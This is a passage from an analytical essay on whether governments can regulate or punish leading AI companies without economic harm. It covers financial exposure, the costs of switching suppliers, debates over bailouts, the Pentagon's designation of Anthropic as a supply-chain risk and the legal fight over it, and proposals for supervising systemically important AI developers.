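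Neither company had shares on a stock exchange at that point, so most pension savers were exposed to them indirectly, through companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which own part of them, or Nvidia, which sells them chips. In October 2025, the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500 index of US shares. If those five fell by 40%, a pension fund with half its money in the index would lose about 6% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). That would hurt, but a fall of that size would probably take a general loss of faith in AI, not the suspension of one company. When US internet shares collapsed after 2000, the government let the companies fail.

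Debt is more worrying, because a borrower still owes the money if its customer stops paying. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors, mostly as debt. Oracle, for example, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, soon after reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it.

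Two months later Sam Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or three and a half times the company's annualized revenue in October 2026. Much of this is planned spending rather than debt, and suppliers can renegotiate. If OpenAI failed, the owner of a data centre could rent it to another AI company as long as demand for AI was still strong, but there might be no other tenant if OpenAI had failed because demand had collapsed.

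Rivalry with China, the argument politicians use most readily against restraining an AI company, is weaker against punishing one company than against restricting all of them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If the leading US company is two months ahead of the second, suspending it would cut the American lead to five months, because the other companies would carry on. A rule that stopped all of them would reduce the lead far more.

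### When customers can switch

A bank's depositors can't all withdraw their money at once, because the bank has lent most of it out. Every withdrawal leaves less for the rest, so each depositor has a reason to be first. An AI company's customers have no such reason, because if half of them leave, the model works just as well for the other half, and perhaps faster. Customers can also pay two suppliers at the same time, which makes it easy to move work from one to the other.

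In early 2026, one of Anthropic's business partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Switching is harder when many customers have to switch at once. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 28% of the computing power of the five largest US developers at the end of 2025. The other four would need 39% more computing power than they have to replace it. But OpenAI rents most of its chips, and the owners could rent them to its rivals. Google owns its chips, so it would keep them if regulators suspended its models.

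Some customers also can't use a new model until somebody has approved it. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the security clearance for secret US government work. A company that has spent a year adapting its software to how one model behaves faces a similar but milder delay when it switches. A second supplier doesn't help if both suppliers run on the same cloud service and that service fails.

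The US military's move away from Anthropic shows how long switching AI suppliers can take, even with money and political will. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's models. On 10 September, about a week after that period ended, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off the models and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic.

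He also said the change had gone well and that many users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had argued for the ban and so had a stake in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. That official blamed the systems, which didn't allow AI agents, rather than the new models.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster, some within a day. Three days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on it. Such a late check caused no disaster because AI was still mostly a tool for office work. But that is changing. In September Trump launched America.gov, which uses AI to guide people to federal services. A sudden suspension of the model behind such a site would affect the public directly.

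### The argument over a rescue

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance data centres. A backstop here is a guarantee that taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the word had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that a company that made bad decisions should fail. But OpenAI had recently asked the government to extend manufacturing tax incentives to AI data centres, as Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* pointed out. A tax break for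 a whole industry is different from a promise to save one company, but both make it cheaper for a company to build so much that a later government might be afraid to let it collapse.

David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, quickly responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. White House officials told reporters they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

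Sacks's argument is sound for customers but not for lenders, who can't collect OpenAI's debts from Google. It also assumes that one company fails while the others stay healthy. Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He wasn't asking for a rescue, but a future official could use the same argument to justify one. Governments also promised not to rescue banks, then often rescued them.

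In a letter to the White House, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that taxpayers would have to rescue it (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025)). Nothing public proves that intention, but the danger doesn't depend on it, since a company that only tries to grow as fast as it can will end up just as entangled.

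Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks altogether, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That is true of startups funded by investors, but less true of an industry that borrows trillions to build data centres. The history of failed startups is a poor guide to what a government would do if several large borrowers defaulted together.

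The argument has continued in 2026, mostly among people who want politicians to rule out a rescue in advance. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, an Open Markets Institute report, Sherer urged policymakers to prepare for a crash. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) told Democrats that they could build a lasting majority by rejecting a bailout. Their organisation, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the call in November in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Such promises are easy to make before a crisis, so they are weak evidence of what the same politicians would do during one.

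Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine that opposes the idea. A stake would give the government a new reason to be lenient. If it owned 10% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a penalty that cut the company's value by a quarter would cost the government $35 billion.

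### How the Pentagon punished Anthropic

The best evidence that a government can hurt a leading AI company comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, about as much as the company sold in a single day in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's terms for military users had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

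That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

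Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have been both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

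Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for those like the Pentagon that relied on it. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

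In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government made its written case in a four-page memo, citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for concern. It also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this.

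Other facts made the fear of sabotage seem less credible. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. By April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, but not that it could punish Anthropic for its opinions.

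The appeals court in Washington heard the case about the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges' interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, and pointed out that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views.

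The courts disagreed about the motive, and the result was a narrower punishment. Claude stayed banned from the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocked the ban across the rest of the government and the order against Anthropic doing any business with contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

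Anthropic said the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The company has still grown enormously since. The government took this growth as a sign that the harm was small, but Lin replied that her order had prevented most of it. Both could be partly right, because losing the Pentagon's own contract mattered little to a company of Anthropic's size, while losing every customer that also sells to the Pentagon would have done much more harm.

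The administration tried to cut a leading AI company off from much of its market, during a war and amid competition with China, and no panic followed. This is strong evidence against the idea that leading AI companies are already too big to regulate. It also fits the theory that politicians can pressure a few large firms more easily than many small ones.

But this case doesn't show whether a government would punish a company for being *unsafe*. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its product than its customer did, and the customer punished it. If a safety agency had found a dangerous fault in the model the Pentagon liked best, the Pentagon would have been the company's strongest defender. The presence of willing rivals also mattered. Officials cut off Claude, which they could replace, but kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, which probably had no good substitute at the time.

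The case may also discourage other companies from setting limits. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon's supporters, including Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, answer that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic had to stop.

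### More oversight for suppliers that are hard to replace

European law already treats dependence on a technology company as a reason to watch it more closely. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial regulators identify the technology suppliers that banks, insurers and other financial firms would find hardest to do without. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Accenture, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators directly supervise Amazon but not Anthropic.

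They can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a fine of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months, which totals less than two days' turnover. The stronger threat is that national authorities can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to stop using the supplier. This works only if those firms have an alternative, so the law also requires them to prepare an exit plan for critical services.

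The UK has had similar powers since January 2025, but a year later the Treasury hadn't designated any company. A parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

These regimes protect finance, not the public at large. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a broader category, the "Systemically Important AI Institution". It would cover developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences across the AI industry, because of their models' capabilities, their share of computing power or the number of other systems built on their models. These developers would face stricter requirements, much as the most important banks must hold extra capital.

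Part of the burden would depend on a score for each model, which Mehta calculates as C × A × R. C is the computing power used to train it, A is how independently it can act, and R is how widely people use it. A and R are measured from 0 to 1, relative to the most independent and most widely used models. Suppose a model has C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.1 while only the company's own researchers use it, giving it a score of 8. If the company connects it to systems across the industry and R rises to 0.6, the score becomes 48, though the model hasn't changed. The company would then have to do more testing, bring in more outside auditors or slow the release.

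Mehta acknowledges that bank regulation is an imperfect model for AI. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there is no equivalent check for AI. Bond prices signal trouble at a bank, but no market continuously prices the danger of a model. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but money doesn't help once a dangerous model is out of control. A government could also use a designation to retaliate against a company it disliked, so Mehta wants courts to be able to review designations and legislators to renew the scheme regularly. These safeguards seem like the minimum after the Anthropic case.

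### Whether the label promises a rescue

Critics of designation in banking have long objected that when the government lists institutions as too important to fail, lenders will assume it would rescue those institutions. An AI company on such a list could then borrow more cheaply than its smaller competitors, and designation would increase the dependence on the company that it was meant to control.

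The objection is reasonable, but companies have treated the label as a burden. The insurer MetLife sued the US government to get rid of its designation and won in 2016. General Electric sold most of its finance business and lost its label the same year. Both apparently thought the extra rules cost more than any promise of rescue was worth. Keeping the list secret, or having none, doesn't remove the expectation of a rescue. The largest US banks borrowed more cheaply during the 2008 crisis, before any official list existed.

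A government can weaken the signal by planning to save the service rather than the company. British rules forbid a designated supplier from suggesting that its status amounts to a regulator's endorsement. Regulators could require an AI developer to hold a reserve that would keep its models running during a bankruptcy, and to have an agreement with a cloud company to take over if necessary. If running the models cost $2 billion a month, a three-month reserve would be $6 billion. Shareholders could lose everything and lenders could take losses while customers looked for another supplier.

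That plan wouldn't work for a company whose model was itself the problem, since a regulator would want a dangerous model shut down. Customers would need an older model or a competitor's to fall back on, and would need to have tried it beforehand. Mehta's proposal includes plans for shutting a model down in an emergency, partly because writing them would reveal who depends on it. A regulator could go further and ask a hospital or a tax office to work without its main model for a day.
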